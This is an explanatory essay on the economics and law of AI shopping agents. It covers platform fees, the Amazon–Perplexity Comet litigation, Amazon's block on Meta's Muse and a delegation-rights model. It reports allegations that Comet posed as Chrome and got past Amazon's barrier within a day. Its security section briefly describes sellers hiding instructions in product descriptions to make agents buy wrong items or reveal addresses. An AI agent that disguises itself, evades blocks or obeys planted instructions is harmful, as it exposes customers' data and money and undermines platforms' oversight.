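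Agents may misunderstand what their users want, especially when a choice depends on many characteristics. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which an AI "clone" can search an unlimited number of possible partners but represents its user imperfectly. When enough characteristics matter, a person does better by meeting just two people than by relying on the clone. Such misunderstandings are a bigger problem for finding a flatmate than for buying a known model of shoe.

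Even accurate information can weaken price competition. In the model in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026), cheaper search helps buyers even after sellers adjust their prices, but more informative search can leave them worse off. For example, a basic search might find three caterers who seem suitable and compete on price. A deeper search might show that only one can handle a guest's allergy, and that caterer can charge more. The buyer gets a better match, but the higher price may outweigh that benefit.

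The effect of lower search costs also depends on when buyers see prices. In Diamond's market, buyers must visit a shop to learn its price. Online marketplaces usually show the price first, and buyers then spend time checking whether the product suits them. Choi, Dai and Kim (2016), in *Shopping and Pricing on Online Marketplaces*, found that lower search costs raise prices in such a market. A low advertised price helps a seller get looked at first, but being first matters less when buyers can easily look at everything.

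### An accurate ranking that leaves a buyer worse off

Guo and colleagues model a market with three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. A platform hosts two of them and takes a fixed percentage of their sales. Without AI, buyers see only those two and give too much weight to either price or quality, whichever differs more between them in percentage terms.

The model compares two kinds of AI. Both can find all three products and know exactly what each buyer wants. Under "assistance", the AI recommends the two best products for the buyer, who then chooses between them with the same bias as before. Under "delegation", the AI picks the best product and the buyer only approves the purchase. Sellers set their prices knowing which system buyers will use.

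The following example applies the model to a platform that hosts A and C. The qualities of A, B and C are in the ratio 10:6:5, and buyers give the less noticeable attribute 65% of its proper weight. The buyer in the table values A at $270, B at $162 and C at $135.

| | No AI | Assistance | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of A | $111 | $83 | $128 |
| Price of B | Not shown | $10 | $15 |
| Price of C | $28 | $4 | $6 |
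| This buyer's purchase | A | B | B |
| Value to this buyer, minus price | $159 | $152 | $147 |
| Change in all buyers' total gain | – | +14% | +1% |
| Change in platform's commission income | – | −38% | −4% |

With AI assistance, A is still the buyer's best choice and costs $28 less than before. The AI correctly ranks A first and B second. But A costs about eight times as much as B, so the buyer focuses on price and gives quality only 65% of its full weight. The buyer then sees a gain of about $92 from A and about $95 from B, and chooses B. Compared with the original purchase, the buyer saves $101 but gives up $108 of quality. Guo and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox".

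Delegation removes the biased comparison, so at any given set of prices it cannot leave a buyer worse off. However, the maker of A can now charge $128, because the agent gives full weight to A's higher quality. At that price, B is the best purchase for this buyer, who still ends up worse off than before AI.

Assistance can also raise prices if the platform hosts A and B and the AI introduces the low-quality product C. Because the maker of B has to charge everyone the same price, it may decide that competing with C for thrifty buyers would lose too much money on its other sales. If it gives up those buyers and raises its price, A faces less competition and becomes more expensive too, and the platform's income rises. Delegation can raise both prices on the same platform if C is a poor enough substitute for A and B.

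The platform's income can rise or fall even when the AI ranks products faithfully. The model leaves out production costs and holds the commission rate fixed, so it cannot show whether competition would force that rate down.

### What price-comparison sites did

Shahidi and colleagues report that the internet largely failed to make sellers of the same product charge the same low price. Price differences persisted on Shopper.com, for example. Many economists had expected prices to converge because buyers could check every shop in seconds, and optimists now expect the same of agents.

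The failure may have been partly due to the value of people's time. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that as people become more productive, they give up more by spending an hour comparing prices, which offsets some of the benefit of faster tools. Agents could save people much of that time. But differences in trust, delivery or service between shops would remain, and these can also keep prices from converging.

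Comparison sites can help buyers even when prices still range widely. In Stahl's model, prices vary most of the time, yet the average is $12.25 when half the buyers compare and $20 when nobody does. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to know what people paid and what they would have paid without the sites, and the range of listed prices on Shopper.com doesn't show either.

Easier search may even have raised prices for products that differ. Shahidi and colleagues cite the Ellisons' 2018 study of used books as an example. A local shop has to sell an obscure book to someone who happens to walk in. Online, the seller can wait for the reader who wants it most and will pay more.

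Early evidence on AI shopping tools mainly concerns how much people buy. Lucier and colleagues cite retail field experiments in which such tools turned more visits into purchases. More sales do not show that buyers paid less, and they would benefit a platform that earns commission.

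## The case that today's platforms will keep their place, and earn much of it

Even if agents take over finding and comparing products, somebody still has to store and ship them, catch payments made with stolen cards and handle returns. People who expect today's platforms to keep their place argue that much of what sellers pay covers this work, so easier comparison would not remove the fees. They also argue that a marketplace can add an agent more easily than an agent provider can build warehouses.

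### What an agent does not replace

Amazon says it can handle storage, picking, packing, shipping, customer service and returns for independent sellers. A marketplace also has to check payments for fraud, collect reviews and remove fake ones. In the earlier $100 shoe purchase, the marketplace kept $12 and needed $8 of it to maintain its service. Suppose $5 of that $8 pays for delivery, payment and returns, and $3 for the catalogue, reviews and fraud checks. An agent that compares every shop perfectly would put pressure only on the remaining $4. Agents might add to the $8 if their mistakes led to more returns.

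Webster (2026) suggests in *As AI Assistants Fight Over Shoppers, Infrastructure Gets Paid Either Way* that the best business in AI shopping may be making sure orders get paid for, delivered and put right when something goes wrong. A company that does this can earn money whichever agent people choose.

However, sellers can buy some of these services without selling on a marketplace. Hundreds of thousands of merchants in 11 countries use Amazon's warehouses for orders placed elsewhere, according to the company release *Amazon Lets Merchants Add Free Prime Delivery to Their Own Websites* (2026). American merchants who do so can now offer Prime, Amazon's fast delivery service, on their own sites at no added cost. An agent could send a buyer to an independent shop and still get Amazon's delivery, and Amazon would earn a delivery fee but no sales commission. The cost argument explains why sellers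 would still pay for warehouses, but not why marketplaces would keep the rest of their fees.

### Why platforms might benefit from adding their own agents

In early 2026 the International Center for Law & Economics sent the Autorité de la concurrence comments on conversational agents. It urged the authority not to presume harm when a company builds an agent into its existing services, because integration can save users trouble and make the services work better together. For example, a marketplace's own agent already has the shopper's address and card details, and the shopper can complain to the same company if the parcel doesn't arrive.

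ICLE also argues that integration can eliminate "double marginalisation", where two companies each add a profit margin to the same sale. Suppose each sale costs a marketplace $8 and an agent provider $2. If their fees total $22, there are no sales, and each dollar off that total brings 100 more sales. Each company sets its fee without counting the sales the other loses when that fee rises.

| Arrangement | Marketplace's fee | Agent's fee | Total | Sales |
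|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies, neither with rivals | $12 | $6 | $18 | 400 |
| One company owns both, without rivals | – | – | $16 | 600 |
| One marketplace, many competing agents | $14 | $2 | $16 | 600 |
| Competition among marketplaces and among agents | $8 | $2 | $10 | 1,200 |

Integration lowers the total fee by $2, but the combined company still charges $6 above cost. Competition among agents lowers the total just as much without a merger. The marketplace then earns $3,600 above cost, compared with $1,600 in the first case. It therefore has reason to welcome cheap agents if they bring it buyers, though less if they help those buyers shop elsewhere.

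A company can offer an agent without training its own model by renting one or running one that is free to download. This makes entry cheaper for established platforms as well as newcomers. Amazon's purchasing agent, for example, runs partly on Anthropic's Claude. ICLE warns that a platform can become dependent on a partner whose model it uses, and notes that Microsoft now uses both its own and outside models for its assistant Copilot.

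ICLE cites a rise in funding for agent start-ups, from about $24 million in 2020 to $3.8 billion in 2024, as evidence that the market remains open. ChatGPT had about 86% of chatbot traffic in the year to March 2025, but its share fell to 65% by January 2026 as Google's Gemini grew. Meta's assistant still had a market share below 1%, even though Meta had built it into WhatsApp. If that figure counts only website visits, it would miss people who used the assistant inside WhatsApp.

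This evidence supports ICLE's case against early regulation better than it supports the prediction that platforms will keep their place. If WhatsApp's huge audience could not make Meta's assistant popular, a marketplace cannot assume that its customers will choose its agent. ICLE also acknowledges that European and American authorities have found some companies harmed competition by tying one product to another, as Google did with its app store and search engine on Android phones.

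Defenders of platforms add that companies invest because they expect to profit. ICLE warns that rules imposed too early could discourage experiments with new products and business models. A fee cap that removed quasi-rents could make a company less willing to build its next warehouse. However, a marketplace that keeps agents out reduces the profit that agent developers can expect, so protecting the marketplace's income could discourage them from investing.

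### Do outside agents take a free ride?

Free-riding means using something without helping to pay for it. A marketplace might make the argument against outside agents as follows:

1. It spends $3,000 a month on the catalogue, reviews and fraud checks for running shoes. It sells 1,000 pairs, so this costs $3 a pair.
2. An agent reads the catalogue and reviews and chooses a pair.
3. The agent buys that pair on the seller's own website for $88. The marketplace avoids the $5 cost of delivery and returns, but receives nothing towards the $3,000.
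4. As more agents do this, the marketplace has to spend less on the catalogue or charge its remaining customers more, which drives some of them away.
5. The reviews get worse, and the agents lose the information they relied on.

The marketplace could lose many sales before step 4 became necessary. Each sale brings in $12 and costs $5, leaving $7 towards the $3,000 a month spent on the catalogue and the checks. Since 429 sales would cover that, agents could take 571 of the 1,000 monthly sales, and the marketplace would lose rent but still cover its costs. If it charged $8 a sale, losing a single sale would leave it short. The free-riding argument is therefore weaker for platforms that earn large rents.

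A marketplace could also charge agents to read its pages. In this example, a fee of $3 for each pair bought elsewhere would replace the missing contribution. The right price is harder to set in practice, because sellers write most of the product descriptions and customers write the reviews, though the marketplace can fairly ask to be paid for collecting and checking this material.

The marketplace still earns its commission, however, if the agent's user buys and pays there. If $9 of the marketplace's $12 comes from commission and $3 from sponsored listings, which the agent ignores, the marketplace loses the $3 and keeps the $9.

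| What happens | Marketplace's income | Marketplace's cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person browses and buys there | $12 | $8 | $4 |
| An agent reads there and buys elsewhere | $0 | $3 | −$3 |
| An agent reads and buys there | $9 | $8 | $1 |

In the last case the buyer has not taken the service for free, because the sale still covers the cost of every service the buyer used. Losing $3 of advertising income hurts the marketplace, but it would lose the same amount with a person who never looked at the sponsored listings. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, thinks retailers like Amazon want to keep shoppers' attention so that they can sell it to advertisers and suggest extra purchases.

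Advertising may, however, pay for part of the service. If the marketplace earned $7 from commission and $5 from advertising, each purchase by an agent would leave it $1 short. It could raise its commission to make up the difference, and sellers who no longer needed to advertise there could afford the increase. Raising the commission would be harder if, as Stocker and Lehr suggest, sellers moved their advertising budgets to agent providers.

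Amazon gave other reasons for blocking Meta's Muse: security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). These could justify conditions on how an agent behaves even if the agent costs the marketplace nothing.

### Amazon's agent in other companies' shops

Amazon also uses an agent to buy from other companies for its customers. In February 2025 it introduced Shop Direct, which adds listings for products that Amazon doesn't sell. By March 2026, according to Amazon, Shop Direct covered over 100 million products from more than 400,000 outside merchants. Customers can follow a link to the merchant's website or, for tens of millions of the products, tap "Buy for Me" to have Amazon's agent place the order.

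With Amazon's Buy for Me, the customer confirms the address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method on an Amazon checkout page. The agent then enters the customer's details on the merchant's website and completes the purchase. The merchant delivers the product and handles returns and customer service, while the customer can track the order in Amazon's app. Buy for Me is an outside agent on the merchant's website, just as Muse would be on Amazon.

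Amazon takes no commission on these purchases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026). In Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026), Amazon's Amanda Doerr declined to discuss plans for making money from Shop Direct, but said the wider selection would help make Amazon "a trusted first place" to start shopping. Shop Direct also gives Amazon product data from outside its own store. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent analyst, thought the data would help Amazon but found the benefit to merchants unclear.

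When Amazon launched Buy for Me, it said brands could choose whether to take part, but it listed many of them without asking, and they had to email the company to opt out. The founder of the clothing brand Mochi Kids found 4,000 of her products on Amazon, as The Decoder reported, and had received about 16 orders through Buy for Me in roughly two months. The stationery supplier Hitchcock Paper received dozens of orders for a stress ball it didn't sell. De Liu, a professor at the University of Minnesota, told the Star Tribune that Amazon's methods raised serious ethical concerns and were in a legal grey area.

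Amazon has since given merchants more control over their listings. Since March 2026 they have been able to send Amazon their catalogues through outside data services. Schock (2026) reports in *Amazon Shop Direct* that merchants can now also use a free portal to connect directly and see which products are visible, and can leave at any time. Still, Amazon treats other companies' shops differently from its own. It has sued Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon, and said such agents should "respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part.

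Buy for Me does not free-ride on merchants' sales, because the merchants receive the order and the payment. Their complaints were about errors, consent and their reputations. Similarly, when an outside agent pays at Amazon's checkout, Amazon keeps the sale but may still have good reasons to object to how the agent behaves.

Shop Direct may help Amazon charge merchants fees later. A merchant that gets 16 orders from Amazon can easily refuse to pay for them. If most of its customers reached it only through Amazon, it would accept a much higher fee, like the shoe shop that depended on an agent. There is little sign of such dependence yet. In March 2026 Amazon said it had referred customers "millions of times", which probably averages less than one referral per product. Amazon also cannot tell whether people who follow a Shop Direct link go on to buy.

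Sending customers elsewhere costs Amazon money. In the model by Guo and colleagues, a platform loses commission when its AI finds buyers a better product outside the platform. Once AI can reach every product, the platform does best by hosting the two best products and letting an agent choose for the buyer, but it may still earn less than before AI. Amazon may accept that risk to keep people from starting their shopping with another company's agent.

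Amazon is weaker in product research than in buying. In November 2026 Reuters reported on an internal Amazon plan, called World Product Graph, to gather data on almost every product for sale anywhere, partly because Amazon's own AI search often gave inaccurate information (*Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents*, published in The Jerusalem Post). Amazon replied that the draft was outdated and did not necessarily reflect its current plans. The story also cites Morgan Stanley research from 2025, in which 16% of online shoppers began their product research on Amazon and 57% on Google. When shoppers already knew which product they wanted, 41% started on Amazon and 23% on Google. Agents could therefore take over much of the research while many purchases still go through Amazon.

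Amazon does admit some outside agents that help its sellers. *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amazon let sellers run their Amazon businesses from Anthropic's Claude. Such agents may bring more goods to the marketplace, whereas an agent working for a buyer may take the buyer elsewhere.

### Telling rent from cost recovery

If a platform says its fees only cover its costs, an economist can compare its total income, including advertising, with those costs plus a normal return for its owners.

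Shared costs make it difficult to measure rent by comparing fees with costs. Suppose a warehouse costs $10 million a year and ships a million parcels for outside sellers and a million for the platform's own shop. Dividing the cost by parcels gives $5 each. If the sellers' goods take up 70% of the space, dividing it by space gives $7 for each of their parcels. A $6 fee therefore yields a $1 profit by the first method and a $1 loss by the second. The comparison can also miss rent that the company wastes, because unnecessary spending counts as a cost, and it can count the reward for a risky investment as rent.

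The price of a service sold separately offers a partial check. Amazon charges merchants for storing and delivering orders from their own websites, so an economist could compare that charge with what Amazon collects for the same work on marketplace orders. But the separate price may include a profit too. In September 2026 Amazon offered some sellers savings of 15% to 25% on these deliveries for six months. Part of the usual fee was above cost if Amazon still covers its costs at the lower price, but the usual margin can't be inferred from the discount if Amazon is losing money to attract customers.

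Economists can avoid some of these accounting problems by looking at changes in fees. If a marketplace raises its fee from $12 to $14 while its costs and service stay the same, it keeps $2 more, whatever those costs are. That $2 is rent unless the old fee was too low to keep the service going. Amazon's Buy for Me, for example, is free to merchants but costs money to run. If each order cost $1.20, the rough French estimate for a complex agent task, a 5% commission would lose 20 cents on a $20 purchase and earn $3.80 on a $100 one. So introducing such a fee would not by itself prove that Amazon was earning a rent.

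This test also misses rent that grows while the fee stays the same. If robots cut the marketplace's costs from $8 to $6 a sale and the marketplace still charged $12, its rent would rise from $4 to $6. Part of that increase may be needed to pay for the robots.

Another approach is to compare the platform's fees in places or products where it has strong rivals with its fees where it has none. If it charges $9 with rivals and $12 without, the extra $3 may be rent. But deliveries may cost more in the second place, or the platform may be charging less than cost in the first to drive a rival out. Comparing margins instead of fees allows for differences in cost, but those costs must then be measured, which is again a problem. Rivals may also fail to lower the fee. In a competitive bottleneck, three marketplaces may all charge sellers $12, the same as a platform without rivals, and the comparison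 would find no difference even if all three were charging far more than their costs.

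## Whether a platform may shut out its customers' own agents

An agent can put pressure on a marketplace's fees only if it has access to the marketplace. In the earlier shoe example, an agent might read the marketplace's $100 price and the seller's own $88 price on public pages, but delivery dates, members' discounts and the final total often appear only after the customer logs in. If the marketplace keeps the agent out of the customer's account, the agent can't compare those terms, place an order, or cancel a repeat order and move it to a cheaper shop. Customers have to do these things themselves, and many won't bother.

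### When blocking pays

In the shoe example, the marketplace keeps $7 from an ordinary purchase after the costs of delivery, payment and returns, and $4 from a purchase by an agent that ignores advertising. Suppose 100 customers start using such agents. If the marketplace admits the agents and 60 of these customers still buy there, it keeps $240. If it blocks the agents, it keeps $7 from each customer who goes back to buying there themselves, so blocking earns more if at least 35 of the 100 go back.

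A marketplace with competitive prices has less reason to block agents. If the agents of 90 of the 100 customers chose to buy there, it would have $360 left, and blocking them would make it more money only if at least 52 customers went back.

A marketplace that can refuse agents can also charge for their entry. If 80 customers would go back, blocking agents would leave the marketplace with $560. It would then want at least $320 from agent providers to admit their agents, or $5.33 for each of the 60 purchases, even though those purchases cost no more to serve than any others.

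An independent shop that sells no advertising earns as much from an agent's purchase as from any other. It gains from blocking agents only if more customers would come back to shop for themselves than the agents would bring, and a little-known shop can't count on that.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start purchases. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store.

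The companies also disagreed over whether the assistant had to identify itself. A browser sends each website a short line of text, the user-agent string, that names the browser. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*, Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so that the assistant looked like a human customer. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. According to the same article, Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent a letter on October 31 demanding that Perplexity stop, and sued in November.

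Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal law, a company can sue someone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 in damages. Amazon argued that Perplexity's conduct was just as unlawful even though its "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and said the demand threatened users' choice of assistant.

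Comet's users had given it permission to enter their accounts, but Amazon had not. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), favoured Amazon. In it, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform could withdraw an outside company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied this reasoning to AI agents.

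On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's store while the case continued. She considered the question close but thought Amazon likely to win, and found that a user's permission did not count as Amazon's permission (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law*, 2026). The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it while considering Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

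### How Comet's design decided the appeal

Comet runs on the user's own computer, but the model that directs its assistant runs on Perplexity's servers. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, four things happen:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
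4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's directly. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction, largely for this reason. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The judges found that Perplexity itself did not communicate with Amazon's servers. They also found that Perplexity did not use the assistant as a tool to get in, because it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

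The assistant could not be the intruder either, because the federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and that word covers people and companies. The judges wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The court was also concerned that, under Amazon's reading of the law, a customer who used Comet's assistant might have been guilty of helping Perplexity to break in. Because the same law defines a crime, courts resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. The judges added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

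To reach this result, the court had to explain why *Power Ventures* was decided differently. The company Power Ventures had caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and the 2016 court had assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook's servers. The judges found Comet closer to the browser extension in a later case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*. That extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's assistant was more active than the extension, but neither software company's servers contacted the platform's servers.

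Where the agent runs makes little difference to the economics of the dispute. Amazon loses the same advertising income whether the agent runs on a laptop or in a data centre, and the customer makes the same purchase. But the ruling gives providers a reason to run agents through software on the user's device, which could help companies that already supply the browser or the phone, such as Google and Apple.

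Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that website owners were entitled, and "best positioned", to guard against rogue agents (MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). The court left its ruling in place on September 10.

After the August ruling, the case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon says server evidence contradicts what Perplexity told the judges, and that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers did contact its own, the reasoning of the August ruling would no longer fit the facts.

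### What Amazon can still do

The ruling does not require Amazon to admit any agent, and Amazon can still try to detect and block them. Comet's quick update in August 2025 suggests, however, that a determined provider may get around such blocks. Doing so could also expose the provider to claims under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor lists the federal ban on bypassing digital locks among the laws that the court did not consider.

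Amazon can also enforce its contract with customers. The court noted in a footnote that its decision "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service. In an earlier dispute, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit in 2022 that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was not hacking. But the district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

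A platform might also sue an agent provider for trespass to its servers or for inducing customers to break their contracts. The Ninth Circuit expressly left such claims open.

The ruling may also put customers at legal risk. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, asks what it means for customers if they are the ones accessing Amazon. A marketplace would look bad suing its own shoppers, but it could threaten to close their accounts. Someone with years of orders, a paid membership and digital purchases might stop using an agent rather than risk losing their account.

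The ruling offers less protection to agents that run on remote servers. Meta's Muse works in a virtual machine, an isolated section of a server. If Muse opens Amazon's pages, Meta's computers contact Amazon's directly. A court might still decide that the user makes the visit, but Meta could not rely on the fact that protected Perplexity. Many agents need remote servers because they have to keep working while the user's computer is off.

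The case also does not address whether a dominant marketplace breaks competition law by refusing agents. A refusal could be lawful under a hacking statute and contract law but still be an abuse of market power.

### Amazon blocks Muse and Shopify lets it in

Ten days after the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the Perplexity case, Amazon took technical measures against Meta, a much larger company than Perplexity. It had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta had declined. On the evening of September 20, 2026, people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

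Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. But a customer's own agent is more like a friend who shops with the customer's list. It acts for one person who already has an account, while a delivery app offers a restaurant's meals to the public.

Constantin reports Amazon's complaints that Meta never disclosed that Muse would enter the store, and that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and collects account data. Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history.

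Meta's shares rose by more than 11% the day after Amazon blocked Muse. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*, takes this as a sign that investors did not expect the ban to make Muse less popular. They may have been reacting mainly to Muse's early success on the App Store. Most of what Muse does does not involve Amazon, so losing access to one shop, even the largest, need not drive users away.

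Shopify, which supplies software to independent online shops, instead admitted Muse, as Goswami reported. The difference fits the calculation above. Shopify earns subscription and payment fees from shops, so it gains when an agent brings them sales. Its merchants also have fewer customers who would return to shop by hand if their agents were blocked.

eBay had already restricted agents. It changed its user agreement from February 2026 to prohibit "buy-for-me agents" and other automated systems that place orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission. An agent that finds an item and leaves the person to approve the purchase might satisfy the second part of that rule, but eBay also restricts automated access in general. By reserving the right to grant permission, eBay can admit chosen partners, on terms that could include a fee.

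TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. If a few large marketplaces refuse every outside agent while thousands of small shops admit them, agents will compare the small shops with one another and put little direct pressure on the large marketplaces' fees. The small shops would gain an advantage only among people willing to leave the large marketplaces to use an agent.

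### The security case for keeping agents out

An agent that can spend money and read a customer's orders is attractive to criminals. Someone who broke into an agent provider's systems might reach thousands of shopping accounts at once. A seller could hide instructions in a product description that tell any agent reading it to buy the wrong item or reveal an address. Agents can also make ordinary mistakes much faster than people.

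Amazon's 2025 letter to Perplexity focuses on customer data. According to Amazon (2025), Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories, while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. These terms don't show that anyone has misused the data, but Judge Chesney also found that Comet sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. The screenshots that helped Perplexity under the hacking law are also a privacy risk, because they may show a customer's address and past orders.

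Undeclared agents also make fraud harder to spot. Thieves use software to test stolen passwords and cards, so a marketplace can look for signs that software rather than a person is using an account. If honest agents pose as people, the marketplace has to tell them apart from both customers and thieves, and it may block real customers or miss thefts.

Meta has answered some of these concerns. It says Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", which users place in secure storage. Deutscher describes a second agent, Sentinel, that reviews purchases and other sensitive actions and keeps card numbers and passwords from Muse. However, when Amazon blocked Muse, Meta could in theory still see data inside a user's copy of it. Meta was testing a version that would make this impossible and planned to release it by the end of the year.

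Defenders of agents do not generally claim that the agents are safe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, joined Mozilla and others in a brief supporting Perplexity's appeal. After the ruling, it argued that users, not Perplexity, operate the assistant. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, warned against using computer crime laws against tools that automate people's access to their own information, partly because journalists and researchers use such tools to study platforms. These are good reasons not to treat every unwanted agent as a hacker, but they do not show that a shop must accept one.

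A stronger reply is that most of the risks can be handled with measures narrower than a ban. A marketplace could limit how fast agents work, ask the customer to confirm large orders, or refuse only agents that fail a security test. It could also charge for the extra risk. Suppose fraud and mistakes cost the marketplace 50 cents on an ordinary purchase and $1.50 on one made by an agent. A $1 surcharge would cover the difference, and customers who valued using the agent for a purchase at more than $1 would pay it. A surcharge would not be enough if an attack exposed other customers' data, because the harm would fall on those customers rather than the marketplace.

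Amazon already lets its sellers use Claude, which suggests that it can manage some of the security risks of agents. A buyer's account holds different data from a seller's, and an agent that clicks through ordinary pages is harder to supervise. But if security were its only concern, Amazon could offer buyers' agents controlled access too.

Amazon's complaints about the quality of shopping through an agent are weaker reasons for a ban. In its letter, Amazon says that Comet did not offer to add products to an existing delivery, but a customer who cares about this can stop using the agent. A shopper may miss Amazon's personal recommendations or be glad to avoid them, but Amazon loses a chance to sell something extra either way.

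Every narrower measure requires agents to identify themselves. Amazon's terms already require agents to include identifying text in their requests. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so providers have a reason to hide their agents. Providers could safely disclose them only once platforms gave up the right to refuse an agent merely for being an agent.

### Who should control access: the delegation-rights model

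*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) discusses such a bargain. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let software use the account for them. The agent acts in the user's name and may do only what the user could already do by hand, and the user must be able to withdraw this authority at any time. The right would not let an agent collect data freely, defeat tests designed to keep out bots or override security controls. If Comet posed as Chrome and evaded Amazon's barrier, as Amazon says, it would probably not qualify while doing so.

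The model has a user, an agent provider and a platform, and compares three ways of allocating control:

- **Platform control:** the platform may refuse any agent.
- **User control:** the user may bring any agent.
- **Certified delegation:** the platform must admit agents that meet a standard for matters such as security, record-keeping and use of data, and may refuse the rest.

Each party first decides how much to invest. The user spends time setting up the agent, the provider adapts it to the platform, and the platform builds fraud checks and other infrastructure. After investing, they bargain over the gains. Zhang and Xu assume that the parties cannot settle everything by contract in advance, because nobody can foresee how agents, websites and security threats will change.

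Suppose that a user, a marketplace and an agent's provider divide their gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution across all the orders in which the three could join. The agent can create $120 of value a year for the user on the marketplace, but only after its provider spends $45 on adapting it. Under platform control, the agent creates nothing unless all three parties take part, so each gets $40. The provider would lose $5 and does not invest. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because once the provider has spent its $45, the marketplace can threaten to block the agent and demand a share of the gains.

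Under user control, the user and the provider can use the ordinary web pages without the marketplace's help. Suppose they would create $90 that way. The marketplace adds the remaining $30 only if it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so it gets $10. The user and the provider get $55 each, and the investment now pays.

User control leaves a security problem. Suppose the agent causes $30 of fraud and other losses, of which the provider bears $5 and the marketplace $25. The provider could prevent them all with an $8 safeguard, but it would save only $5 by doing so. Certified delegation makes the safeguard a condition of entry:

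| Who controls access | User's gain | Provider's gain | Marketplace's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| User | $55 | $5 | −$15 | $45 |
| User, if the agent is certified | $55 | $2 | $10 | $67 |

Certification does best here because a cheap safeguard removes the risk. Platform control can be better when the possible harm is large and hard to prevent. If the losses were $90, no safeguard existed and the provider still bore only $5, the provider would invest under user control and the three parties together would lose $15. Zhang and Xu see the strongest case for platform control where identity, private social connections or the stability of the system is at stake. For example, an agent that reads someone's messages also sees what was written by other people, who never agreed to it.

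User control does better where most of the value comes from the user's and provider's own efforts, and where an agent can work well without the platform's help. The second condition limits what a legal right can achieve, because the marketplace could discourage agents without formally refusing any. If it redesigned its pages so that an uninvited agent could create only $30 of value rather than $90, the provider's share would fall to $45, which would only just cover the provider's investment before any losses from fraud.

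Zhang and Xu also ran simulations in which certification wasted less value than either alternative. They describe these simulations as illustrative. The results depend on parameters they chose to show how the mechanism works, and are not estimates of what would happen at Amazon or any other platform.

The example above also leaves out the rent that a marketplace loses when an agent takes a purchase to a cheaper shop. The buyer or the other seller gains that money, so society as a whole need not be worse off. But the marketplace still has a reason to refuse a perfectly safe agent and to present the refusal as a security measure. Zhang and Xu recognise that a single technical restriction can both protect users and shut out competitors.

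It therefore matters who writes the standard. In the example, a certified provider gains only $2, so if the marketplace could add needless requirements costing $3, it would keep the agent out. The same danger arises when regulators order platforms to open up, as they have in Europe, but allow exceptions for security.

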